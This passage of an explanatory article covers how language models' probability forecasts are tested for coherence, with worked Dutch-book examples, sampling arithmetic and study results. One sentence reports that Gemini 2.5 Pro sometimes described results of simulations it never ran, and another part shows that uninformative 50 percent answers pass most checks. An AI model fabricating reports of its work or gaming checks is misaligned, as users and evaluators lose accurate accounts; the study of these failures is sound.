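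The loss of accuracy is consistent with the theorem that the nearest coherent forecast always scores better. The theorem covers the total score on a question and its negation, while the Brier score in the table covers only the original questions. If the model answers negated questions less well, mixing in those answers could make the original forecasts worse, but nobody has tested this explanation.

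The ExpEvidence repair did better, lowering the average violation on all ten checks and improving the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues don't treat this result as clear evidence, and it comes from a single small model. Each round also asks the model more related questions, so the gain could come from averaging more answers.

Overall, the repairs didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. A model adjusted to do well on Negation may be no better, or much worse, on the other nine rules.

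### Passing with uninformative answers

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes Paraphrase, Negation and ExpEvidence. This forecaster also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr, for a total of seven of the ten checks. In AndOr, for example, both sides of the equation are 0.5 + 0.5.

The three failures are But, which would require 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5; Cond, which would require 0.5 to equal 0.25; and CondCond, which would require 0.5 to equal 0.125. Cond and CondCond were also the two checks most strongly correlated with accuracy on both sets of questions, perhaps because a model can't pass them just by giving probabilities near 0.5.

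Training a model to pass the checks can make its answers uninformative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models against a bettor that looks for Dutch books on small groups of questions. The training cut violations of Negation to about a hundredth, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training objective solved this.

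### Ten candidates at 11 percent

A check on one rule can miss violations of another. Even checking every rule on every small group of questions wouldn't establish that the whole panel is coherent.

Suppose at most one of ten candidates can win an election, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.11. Any nine of these probabilities are coherent because they add up to 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for all other outcomes. Any smaller group is coherent for the same reason. But all ten add up to 1.10, which is incoherent because the total can't exceed 1. An exact check of every group of nine or fewer would therefore miss the incoherence.

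A bettor who can use all ten answers sells a tenth of a ticket on each candidate. He collects 0.11 and pays out at most 0.10, so the arbitrage profit is 0.01. With only nine of the answers, he can't guarantee any profit.

For any limit on group size, the same construction gives an incoherence that the checks miss. If a tester checks groups of up to k questions, a model can give each of k + 1 candidates a probability slightly above 1/(k + 1). Any k of these probabilities add up to less than 1, but all k + 1 add up to more than 1.

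In this example the hidden contradiction shrinks as the groups grow. Among n candidates who pass in every group of n − 1, none of the equal probabilities can exceed 1/(n − 1), so the arbitrage profit is at most

$$\frac{1}{n-1}-\frac1n=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}.$$

That is 1/6 for three candidates and only 1/90 for ten.

Other panels can contain a large contradiction that even checks on large groups miss. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to every clause in a long random list of three-city clauses like those in Håstad's theorem. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed in 1988 that in almost all such lists, any sufficiently small group of clauses can be true together, because each clause can be matched with its own city, where the right weather makes it true. With enough cities, this holds even for groups of a thousand clauses. But if the list has many more clauses than cities, no weather makes much more than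 7/8 of the clauses true, so the arbitrage profit on the whole list is close to 1/8.

### Three cities that pass in pairs

The earlier loop of Boston, New York and Philadelphia had a similar contradiction, although rain in one city doesn't logically exclude rain in another. More extreme answers make the contradiction larger.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to rain in each of Boston, New York and Philadelphia, and probability 0 to rain in any two of them together. The answers for Boston and New York alone are coherent, because it could rain only in Boston half the time and only in New York the other half. The same is true of the other two pairs.

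Taken together, the answers for all three cities contradict each other. If no two cities ever have rain together, their probabilities of rain can add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5. The contradiction also follows from the pairs, since exactly one city in each pair must have rain. If it rains in Boston, New York must be dry, so it must rain in Philadelphia, which the Boston and Philadelphia answers rule out. If Boston is dry, it must rain in both other cities, which the New York and Philadelphia answers rule out.

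A bettor can exploit the contradiction by selling a sixth of a ticket on each city, for a total of 0.25, and buying a sixth of a ticket on each pair at a price of 0.

| Cities with rain | Collected at the start | Paid out on cities | Received on pairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 1/4 |

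The bettor is guaranteed to win at least 1/12 (about 0.083). No bet can guarantee more, because lowering each single probability to 5/12 and raising each joint probability to 1/12 makes the answers coherent. This guaranteed win is about forty times the average that Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B, but it disappears if the tester leaves out any one of the six answers. For example, without the estimate for rain in both Boston and Philadelphia, the other five answers are coherent, because those two cities could have rain on the same half of the days and New York on the other half.

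Even all ten checks above can miss it. Suppose the model also gives probability 1 to rain in at least one city of each pair, 0 to rain in one city given rain in another, 1 to rain in one city given no rain in another, and 0 to rain in all three. These answers satisfy every rule in the table when the three cities are the base questions. CondCond involves all three cities, but its equation reduces to 0 = 0.

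A tester would find the contradiction by using "rain in Boston or New York" as a base question and combining it with "rain in Philadelphia". The model gives the first probability 1 and the second 0.5, so the probability that both are true must be 0.5. But both are true only if it rains in Philadelphia and in at least one of the other two cities, and the model gives that probability 0.

### How much do the checks cover?

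Dragonevskiy describes a ladder of bounded checks in which the bettor can use at most k questions at a time. The bettor's best guaranteed profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the arbitrage profit of the whole panel when k includes every question. A violation on a small tuple therefore proves that the whole panel is incoherent, and the profit on that tuple is a lower limit on the panel's profit, but passing a small check doesn't set an upper limit. For the ten candidates, the profit is zero with up to nine questions and 0.01 with ten.

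Some incoherence in real models appears, or becomes larger, only when more probabilities are checked together. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 items where exactly one of three labels applied. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels, requested separately, added up to 1.14 on average. The average for a single label was 0.38, so two labels typically added up to about 0.76, which is consistent with exactly one of the three applying. Qwen3.8-27B did much worse on the negation check but didn't tend to give the three labels a total above 1, so neither check could have replaced the other.

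Andrews and Sarkar compared panels of different sizes. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next-day returns of two stocks, with 14 events for each stock and 16 joint events that combined a range for one with a range for the other. Including the joint events raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.00244 per unit staked, more than the whole profit of about 0.002 in their basic test with one stock. Part of such an increase could come from having more answers that might be wrong, but panels with richer logical relations were still less coherent when they held the number of events fixed.

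*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested only pairs of statements, using probabilities derived from the internal activity of twelve models. The median distances from coherence were small, from 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. However, because the test checked only pairs, answers like those for the three cities would have passed as perfectly coherent.

Larger tuples cover more, but there are many more of them. A hundred events form 4,950 pairs but 3,921,225 groups of four. For any fixed tuple size, the number of tuples grows only polynomially with the size of the panel, so checking them all never becomes infeasible in the way an exact check can, but asking all the questions soon becomes too expensive.

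In practice, testers check a small fraction of the possible tuples. The 242 website questions in the study by Paleka and colleagues form 29,161 pairs, and each two-event check used about 200 tuples, or fewer than one pair in a hundred. The CondCond check covered about one in 12,000 groups of three. A model picked these tuples for their relevance, so they are closer to what people would ask. But because they weren't a random selection, their failure rates don't estimate how often the tested model would fail on all the possible tuples.

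## How are conditional and joint estimates tested against each other?

Three identities link joint and conditional estimates to the probabilities of single events. The basic one is the product rule:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 for rain in Boston, 0.5 for rain in New York given rain in Boston, and 0.4 for rain in both. The first two imply a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 rather than 0.4, so the three are incoherent. Using bets like those in the earlier conditional ticket example, a bettor can guarantee a gain of 0.10 on total stakes of 2.5 units, an arbitrage profit of 0.04 per unit staked.

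The failure doesn't show which answer is wrong. Lowering the joint estimate to 0.3 would make the three estimates coherent, but so would raising the conditional estimate to 0.67 or the probability for Boston to 0.8.

Applying the product rule in both orders gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)\,P(B\mid A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the model gives 0.4 for rain in New York, it should give 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for rain in Boston given rain in New York. This test needs no joint estimate, which helps when a question about both events would be awkward to word.

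The law of total probability, introduced earlier for rain in two cities, works for any list of alternatives z of which exactly one is true:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain in Boston at 0.6, and the chance of rain in New York at 0.5 if it rains in Boston and 0.25 if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, its overall probability of rain in New York should be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Three of the ten fixed checks by Paleka and colleagues apply the product rule or this law to forecasting questions.

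### What can a conditional question mean to a model?

A tester can state the condition as a supposition, as in "Suppose it rains in Boston tomorrow. How likely is rain in New York?" The tester can instead put evidence in the context, such as a weather report from Boston, and ask about New York.

If the model treats A as a supposition, as intended, all its answers rest on the same information, so a violation of the product rule shows that they are incoherent. If A is instead given as evidence in the context, the model has new information before it answers. The test then also assumes conditionalization, the principle that after learning A, a forecaster should give B the probability it previously gave B on the supposition of A. A model can violate this principle through how it updates, even if its answers are coherent both before and after it sees the evidence.

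The model may also assign some probability to the evidence being false. If it assigns a 20 percent chance that the report of rain in Boston is false, then with the numbers above its probability of rain in New York should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. A tester who treats 0.45 as the probability given rain in Boston will expect a joint estimate of 0.27 and wrongly fail a model that answers 0.3.

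*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction between a report and the event it describes into the design of Scientist AI, a proposed system. Its central model, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements in ordinary language are to be true. The training data would record most sources as claims, such as "this newspaper reported rain in Boston". It would use the plain form, "it rained in Boston", for direct measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses. The Predictor could then give one probability conditional on the report and another conditional on the rain. The paper sets out requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but does not give a complete algorithm.

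Supposing that something happened also differs from supposing that someone makes it happen. Potash gives models a table of 500 batteries from two production lines. Technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, and slow-charged batteries from that line lasted much better than those from the older line. Of all the slow-charged batteries, 59.8 percent kept most of their capacity. The table implies that only 52.6 percent would have done so if technicians had charged every battery slowly. The product rule uses the conditional probability, 59.8 percent, so a model that answers as if the question were about an intervention will fail the test without being incoherent.

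The seven models that Potash tested rarely confused observing a condition with imposing it. On ten tests of this kind, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one such mistake. When asked about imposing slow charging on all the batteries, DeepSeek gave 0.6735, the observed rate among slowly charged ones. Its own answers to the component questions implied the correct answer, 0.605.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* presents the model with a sentence of the form "Given x, P" instead of asking it a conditional question. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, then estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true, false or neither. In the logic the paper uses, a conditional with a false supposition is neither true nor false. If the probability of rain is 0.6 in Boston and 0.3 in both Boston and New York, "Given rain in Boston,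 rain in New York" is true with probability 0.3, false with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.4. The paper uses the probability of "true", here 0.3, whereas the ordinary conditional probability is 0.5. The small distances from coherence it reports therefore measure departures from the rules of this three-valued logic, and don't show that the models satisfy the product rule.

### Rebuilding a probability from a hidden cause

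*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tests whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability when the model has to infer the alternatives from records. In one problem, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful newspapers are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. The model is given a short track record for each newspaper, but not which newspapers are careful.

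The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. The Gazette, one of the papers, is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash used a separate call for each of these probabilities. Testing a hidden factor with K possible states takes 1 + 2K calls: one for the event, K for the states, and K for the event given each state. The conditional questions began "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following", which leaves no reason to doubt the evidence.

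He converted the model's direct answer and the one rebuilt from its other answers to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and took the difference, or residual. A direct answer of 0.35 and a rebuilt answer of 0.307 give a residual of about 0.2. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The problems also covered fault diagnosis and fictionalized claims with several parts. Some versions stated every number, while others used words such as "usually". Potash kept only problems whose correct probabilities for the event and the hidden states lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and in which the hidden factor made a real difference, so that models could not pass trivially.

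| Model | Mean residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 | $18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 | $53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 | $70 |
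| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 | $15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 | $54 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 | $1 |

The two best models had average errors of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. On invented problems that stated every number, all seven models had average residuals of at most 0.055. Residuals were largest on multi-part claims described in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

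Asking each model 1,590 questions, or 1,890 for Haiku, cost about $214 in total, with batch discounts for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models and off-peak prices for DeepSeek. Most of the difference in cost between models comes from the price and amount of reasoning, but more reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

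### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

A model's direct and rebuilt answers may disagree because its answers change with the wording, or because they conflict however the tester words the questions. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual on test i in wording k, and $\bar r_i$ its average over the three wordings. With n tests, the noise variance is

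$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}),$$

and the persistent residual is

$$\sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\right)}.$$

The formula subtracts a third of the noise variance because that much remains after averaging three noisy numbers. If a single test gave residuals of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be 0.2, the variance 0.01 and the persistent residual about 0.19. Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 average zero and have a larger variance, so the formula would attribute all the disagreement to noise.

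Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but Gemini's persistent residual is 0.28 and GLM's is 0.11. This suggests that averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's residual more than Gemini's, though the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT's answers were less noisy than Opus's, which made even a small persistent residual detectable. GPT's interval therefore excludes zero while Opus's includes it, but this doesn't show that GPT is less coherent than Opus.

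In most models, the persistent part varied from problem to problem without a consistent direction, so no fixed correction would remove it. On multi-part claims described in words, Gemini's direct answers averaged 0.32 below its rebuilt ones. Haiku's direct answers tended to be above its rebuilt ones.

When the gap between the direct and rebuilt answers exceeded 0.5, a model's direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth than when the gap was at most 0.1. But across all the tests, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the rebuilt answer was closer in 64 percent of cases for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku.

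*Latent Coherence* is a single-author preprint, and its main comparison uses only 90 problems. The noise estimates come from 83 tests on 57 of those problems. Potash used only one form of conditional question, and the reasoning setting was low for Grok but high for GLM and DeepSeek. He asked each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes any random variation between runs.

### Populations and their subgroups

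The alternatives in the law of total probability can also be groups of people. If a model estimates that 62 percent of city dwellers and 40 percent of other people support a policy, and 60 percent of people live in cities, its estimate for the whole population should be 53.2 percent.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) tests this with binary trees. The researchers split a population in two, split each part again, and so on, then ask a model about the groups at each level. Averaging the model's answers at any level, weighted by group size, gives an estimate for the whole population, and the estimates from all levels should agree. The researchers found widespread disagreement between levels in frontier models across several subject areas.

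When Wolf and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular groups, the estimates rebuilt from small groups were often closer to real human data than the direct ones. They call this the macro fallacy, and conclude that the models contain information about subgroups that their estimates for the whole population don't reliably reflect. The pattern held for different trees and estimation tasks, and prompts that implicitly brought in the subgroups recovered part of the improvement.

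Potash found no such general advantage. This may be because each of his questions includes all the relevant records, so breaking a question down doesn't add knowledge that was missing from the direct question.

### Labels and their categories

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) uses broad categories that contain more specific labels as the alternatives. For the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", the correct category is "numeric" and the correct label is "distance". Joy tested two models that return probabilities instead of text, the commercial model Jev and Laya, which has about 421 million parameters.

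Each model chose among the broad categories, then among all the specific labels, and then among the labels in each category. The questions for the third step began "Assuming the input belongs to", followed by the category. Multiplying a category's probability by a label's probability within that category gives a second estimate of the label's probability, to compare with the direct one. For the tennis question, Jev's probability for "distance" was 0.83 directly and 0.71 by multiplication. Laya's was 0.0001 directly and 0.95 by multiplication.

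Joy used 2,500 texts from three standard datasets, which made 36,000 questions per model. He compared the probability a model gave each category when asked directly with the sum of the probabilities it gave that category's labels. He measured the disagreement by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means exact agreement and 1 means no overlap.

| Dataset | Categories and labels | Model | Total variation | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, rebuilt |
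|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 and 50 | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| | | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | 10 and 150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| | | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | 18 and 60 | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| | | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The same calculation made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate on all three datasets, so a user can't tell from disagreement alone whether to trust the direct answer or the rebuilt one.

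The direct and rebuilt probabilities can also disagree because a model interprets a category name differently from the dataset, even if its judgments about the text don't contradict each other. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label "pay bill" a probability of 1. The dataset files that label under banking, but Jev favoured the category "utility" and gave banking zero, so the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was also zero. Jev had apparently interpreted the request correctly but not the dataset's use of "utility".

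Laya's settings could produce disagreement even if its underlying scores were consistent. It uses a temperature of 0.5 for lists of eleven or more options, about 1 for six to ten, and higher values for shorter lists, so it sharpens its answers more for longer lists. Reordering the options also changed Laya's preferred specific label in 62 to 77 percent of comparisons, and Jev's in 6 to 20 percent. The wording, the options and their order all change between Joy's questions, so his results can't separate their effects.

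### Updating on evidence in the context

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test how well a model updates on evidence in its context. They first looked for Dutch books against three models in 30 sets of forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, most combinations of model and rule had violations in over half of the sets. When a model answered all the questions in one chat, the violation rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Andrews and Sarkar had seen a similar improvement with GPT-OSS-120B. A model that updates well within one conversation could therefore still give incoherent conditional estimates in separate ones.

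One updating test uses 20 Questions, with 40 different target animals. The model estimates how likely each answer is for each candidate animal. It also judges how well each candidate fits all the answers so far, and the program turns these judgments into probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to the estimates for individual answers gives a second set of probabilities, which should match the first.

In the other test, ProteinWorld, the model must identify one of eight invented protein types from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and everything needed to work out how likely each result is, so there is a single correct answer. A failure shows that the model miscalculated or misread the problem, but not that its own estimates conflict.

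Five models did poorly on both tests when they answered without reasoning. By the end, each gave the correct animal or protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did. Three of the models had a reasoning mode, which brought them close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld. In 20 Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning.

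A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer, so a model has to approximate it by simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Given Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the ideal agent. These results concern updating in problems that the prompt fully specifies, where the answer is much easier to calculate than the probability of rain.

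### Averaging over a sample of hidden factors

The hidden factors in Potash's tests have two or three states, so he could ask about every state. But ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Asking for the probability of each combination, the probability of X given each combination, and the overall probability of X would take 2,049 questions. Many combinations would have a probability around 0.001, which a model that answers in whole percentages can't express.

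A tester can instead draw combinations at random and average the model's estimates of X given each one. The draws have to follow the model's own probabilities, so the tester asks for the probability of the first factor, uses a random number to decide whether it is present, then asks for the probability of the second factor given that outcome, and so on through all ten.

The estimates being averaged lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1. With 100 independent draws, the standard error of the average is therefore at most

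$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}}=0.05.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the number of combinations. The table compares the number of questions each method takes, including the direct one.

| Yes-or-no factors | Combinations | Questions for all combinations | Questions for 100 draws, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 301 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,049 | 1,101 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,153 | 2,101 |

Sampling makes little sense for two factors, saves only about half the questions for ten, and is the only practical choice for twenty. If the factors are independent, the tester can ask for each factor's probability once, so 100 draws over ten factors take 111 questions.

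Sampling error can hide small contradictions. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and rebuilt answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but the standard error of a sampled average can be as high as 5 points with 100 draws. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most half a point would take 10,000 draws. The standard error is often below its maximum, though. If every estimate of X lies between 0.3 and 0.5, it is at most 1 point with 100 draws.

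Scientist AI would use this kind of averaging to produce answers as well as to test them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor can answer directly, which is fast but "potentially incoherent", or average over a small sample of hidden statements. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help, such as a proof sketch when the question is whether a conjecture is true. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true and combines these estimates into an answer. Training would also penalize inconsistencies among the probabilities of the hidden statements.

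The limit of 0.05 assumes that combinations are sampled according to the model's probabilities. An Explainer that looks for relevant statements might propose some combinations too often and others too rarely. The standard correction multiplies each estimate by a weight, which is the combination's probability divided by the chance that the Explainer proposes it. If a combination has probability 0.5 but the Explainer proposes it only 5 percent of the time, its weight is 10. Weights this large can make the average much less precise than the limit implies.

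Looking only at the most likely alternative takes even less computation, but it omits the other terms of the sum. Joy gives an example with two categories, which have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best label has a conditional probability of 0.51 in the first category and 0.90 in the second. Choosing the more likely category first leads to a label with an overall probability of 0.28, although the best label in the other category has 0.405. In his experiments, combining all the categories was more accurate than following the most likely one for both models on all three datasets, by between 0.1 and 10.5 percentage points.

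### Ten events in 3,628,800 orders

The product rule extends to any number of events. For ten events, the joint probability is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to the tenth given the other nine. The events can be taken in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a coherent model gives the same product for all of them.

Different orders share many questions. If the tester always lists the suppositions alphabetically, each question depends only on which event it asks about and which of the other nine it supposes. That makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 questions, and there is no need to multiply out all the orders. Any order can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and swapping A and B after a set of suppositions S leaves the product unchanged if

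$$P(A\mid S)\,P(B\mid S,A)=P(B\mid S)\,P(A\mid S,B).$$

There are 45 pairs of events and 2⁸ possible sets S for each pair, so 11,520 such checks cover every order.

This shortcut fails if the order in which the model reads the suppositions affects its answers. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that language models weigh evidence partly by its position in the context and are Bayesian only on average over different orders. To test for this effect, a tester has to vary the order in the prompt, which gives 9,864,100 different questions for ten events. But each order takes only ten questions, so a tester can try a random selection of orders and compare the products.

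The comparison is sensitive to small errors because they compound along the chain. If each of the ten estimates in one order is 5 percent too high, their product is 63 percent too high. So a large disagreement between two orders can come from many estimates that are each only slightly wrong.

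## What can a random sample of checks establish?

One incoherent sub-panel proves that the whole panel is incoherent, because a bettor can place the bets that exploit the sub-panel and ignore the other events.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing one, because a panel can be incoherent even if none of its smaller checks fails, as with the ten candidates at 11 percent. But if a tester draws tuples at random and they all pass, that limits how common failures can be among tuples of the same kind.

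### Estimating a failure rate

If a fraction r of all the tuples fail, the chance that n random draws include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

| Share of tuples that fail | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no tuple in the sample fails. If 300 random tuples all pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all tuples fail, because a higher rate would produce 300 passes less than 5 percent of the time. If 15 of the 300 fail, the estimated failure rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 percent.

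The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of tuples. With a hundred events, 299 draws work equally well for the 4,950 pairs and the 3,921,225 groups of four. But a failure rate of 1 percent means about 50 incoherent pairs or 39,000 incoherent groups of four, and any one of them makes the panel incoherent.

The formula assumes independent draws. Suppose a model's answer for one of 100 cities is so wrong that all 99 pairs containing that city fail, which is 2 percent of the pairs. A tester who draws 45 pairs independently has a 60 percent chance of finding a failure. A tester who instead picks ten cities at random and checks all 45 pairs among them has only a 10 percent chance, because no pair fails unless the city with the wrong answer is among the ten.

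Andrews and Sarkar allow for this kind of dependence by treating the trading date as the unit when they calculate confidence intervals. They chose 50 dates at random from late 2025 and two stocks on each. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. These are estimates for similar stock-days in the same period, and are weak evidence of how often the model would be incoherent on questions about elections or the weather.

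### One bad triple among a hundred events

Random sampling is poor at finding rare contradictions. Suppose a panel covers rain in 100 cities and in every pair of them, and the only contradiction involves three cities, like the one among Boston, New York and Philadelphia. A random sub-panel of ten cities reveals it only if it contains all three, which has probability

$$\frac{10}{100}\times\frac{9}{99}\times\frac{8}{98}\approx 0.00074.$$

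The tester would need 4,036 such sub-panels for a 95 percent chance of finding the contradiction. Each contains 120 triples, so this would take about 484,000 checks, roughly three times the number of triples in the whole panel. A tester looking for contradictions among three cities would do better to check all 161,700 triples once.

Checking every group becomes impossible when a contradiction may involve more events, since 100 events form about 1.7 × 10¹³ groups of ten. Sampling doesn't help much unless the sub-panels are large.

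| Events in each sub-panel | Sub-panels needed, contradiction among 3 events | Sub-panels needed, contradiction among 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,036 | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 424 | 281 million |
| 50 | 24 | about 5,000 |

Larger sub-panels are much more likely to contain the contradiction, but they are harder to check, and those with 50 unrelated events would need column generation.

### What sampling saves

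If the panel contains only single events with known logical relations, such as different candidates winning an election or a bill passing by successive deadlines, the tester needs one answer per event. Once the tester has those answers, checking more sub-panels requires only more computation.

Joint estimates are different, because checking a new sub-panel usually requires new answers from the model. A sub-panel of ten unrelated events has 45 pairs. A hundred random sub-panels of this size would use about 2,960 of the 4,950 pairs in the panel, and 500 would use about 4,900. A tester who checks 4,036 sub-panels will have asked the model about almost every pair, so sampling saves almost no model calls. Sampling still saves computation, because it replaces one linear program over 2¹⁰⁰ atoms with 4,036 programs over 1,024 atoms each.

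For larger tuples, model calls remain the main cost. There are 485,100 questions of the form "C given A and B" about 100 events, so nearly every new tuple requires a new question. This limits how much a tester can afford to learn about an expensive model. Even if the 50 tuples per check that Paleka and colleagues gave o1-preview had been a random sample and all had passed, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would have been 5.8 percent. With 500 tuples, it would have been 0.6 percent.

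### How the choice of tuples affects the result

Sampling tuples uniformly at random gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate among all tuples, but most of those tuples are combinations that nobody would ask about.

Stratified sampling divides the tuples into groups and draws a set number from each. Suppose 1 percent of triples consist of logically linked events, and a model fails 40 percent of these but only 2 percent of the rest. A uniform sample of 300 would contain about three linked triples, too few to estimate their failure rate. Drawing 150 from each group solves this, but to estimate the overall failure rate, the tester must weight each group's rate by its share of all triples. The overall rate is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.4 percent, whereas a simple average of the two rates would give 21 percent. The average that Paleka and colleagues report over their ten rules gives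 each rule the same weight, regardless of how often people ask questions related by that rule.

Ranking combinations by relevance, as Paleka and colleagues did, brings the test closer to ordinary use, but the failure rate among relevant combinations may be higher or lower than among the rest. It may be lower because the model may have learned from texts that discuss the events together. It may be higher because the model can't simply treat the events as independent, which would make the questions harder. Testing a small uniform sample alongside the ranked one would show whether relevant combinations fail more or less often.

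Adversarial selection searches for tuples the model will fail. A contradiction found this way proves incoherence just as well as one found in a random sample, but the proportion of failures depends on the search, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model fails.

### Random and adversarial search in 2023

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares random and adversarial searches. The language models tested are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

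Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the rating. Fluri and colleagues generated such positions at random, then searched for large differences in rating with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions. The table gives the proportion of positions whose difference in rating exceeded each threshold.

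| Difference in rating | Random search | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found many more large failures but fewer small ones. Someone who mistook its results for a random sample would overestimate the engine's rate of large failures and underestimate its rate of small ones.

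Access to a model's internals can also guide the search for inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact of the case, the prediction rarely changed, and only when it had been close to 50 percent. When they paraphrased the fact that the model's attention mechanism weighted most heavily, half of the predictions of "no violation" flipped. Testers who can only use a model through its provider's interface can't select facts this way.

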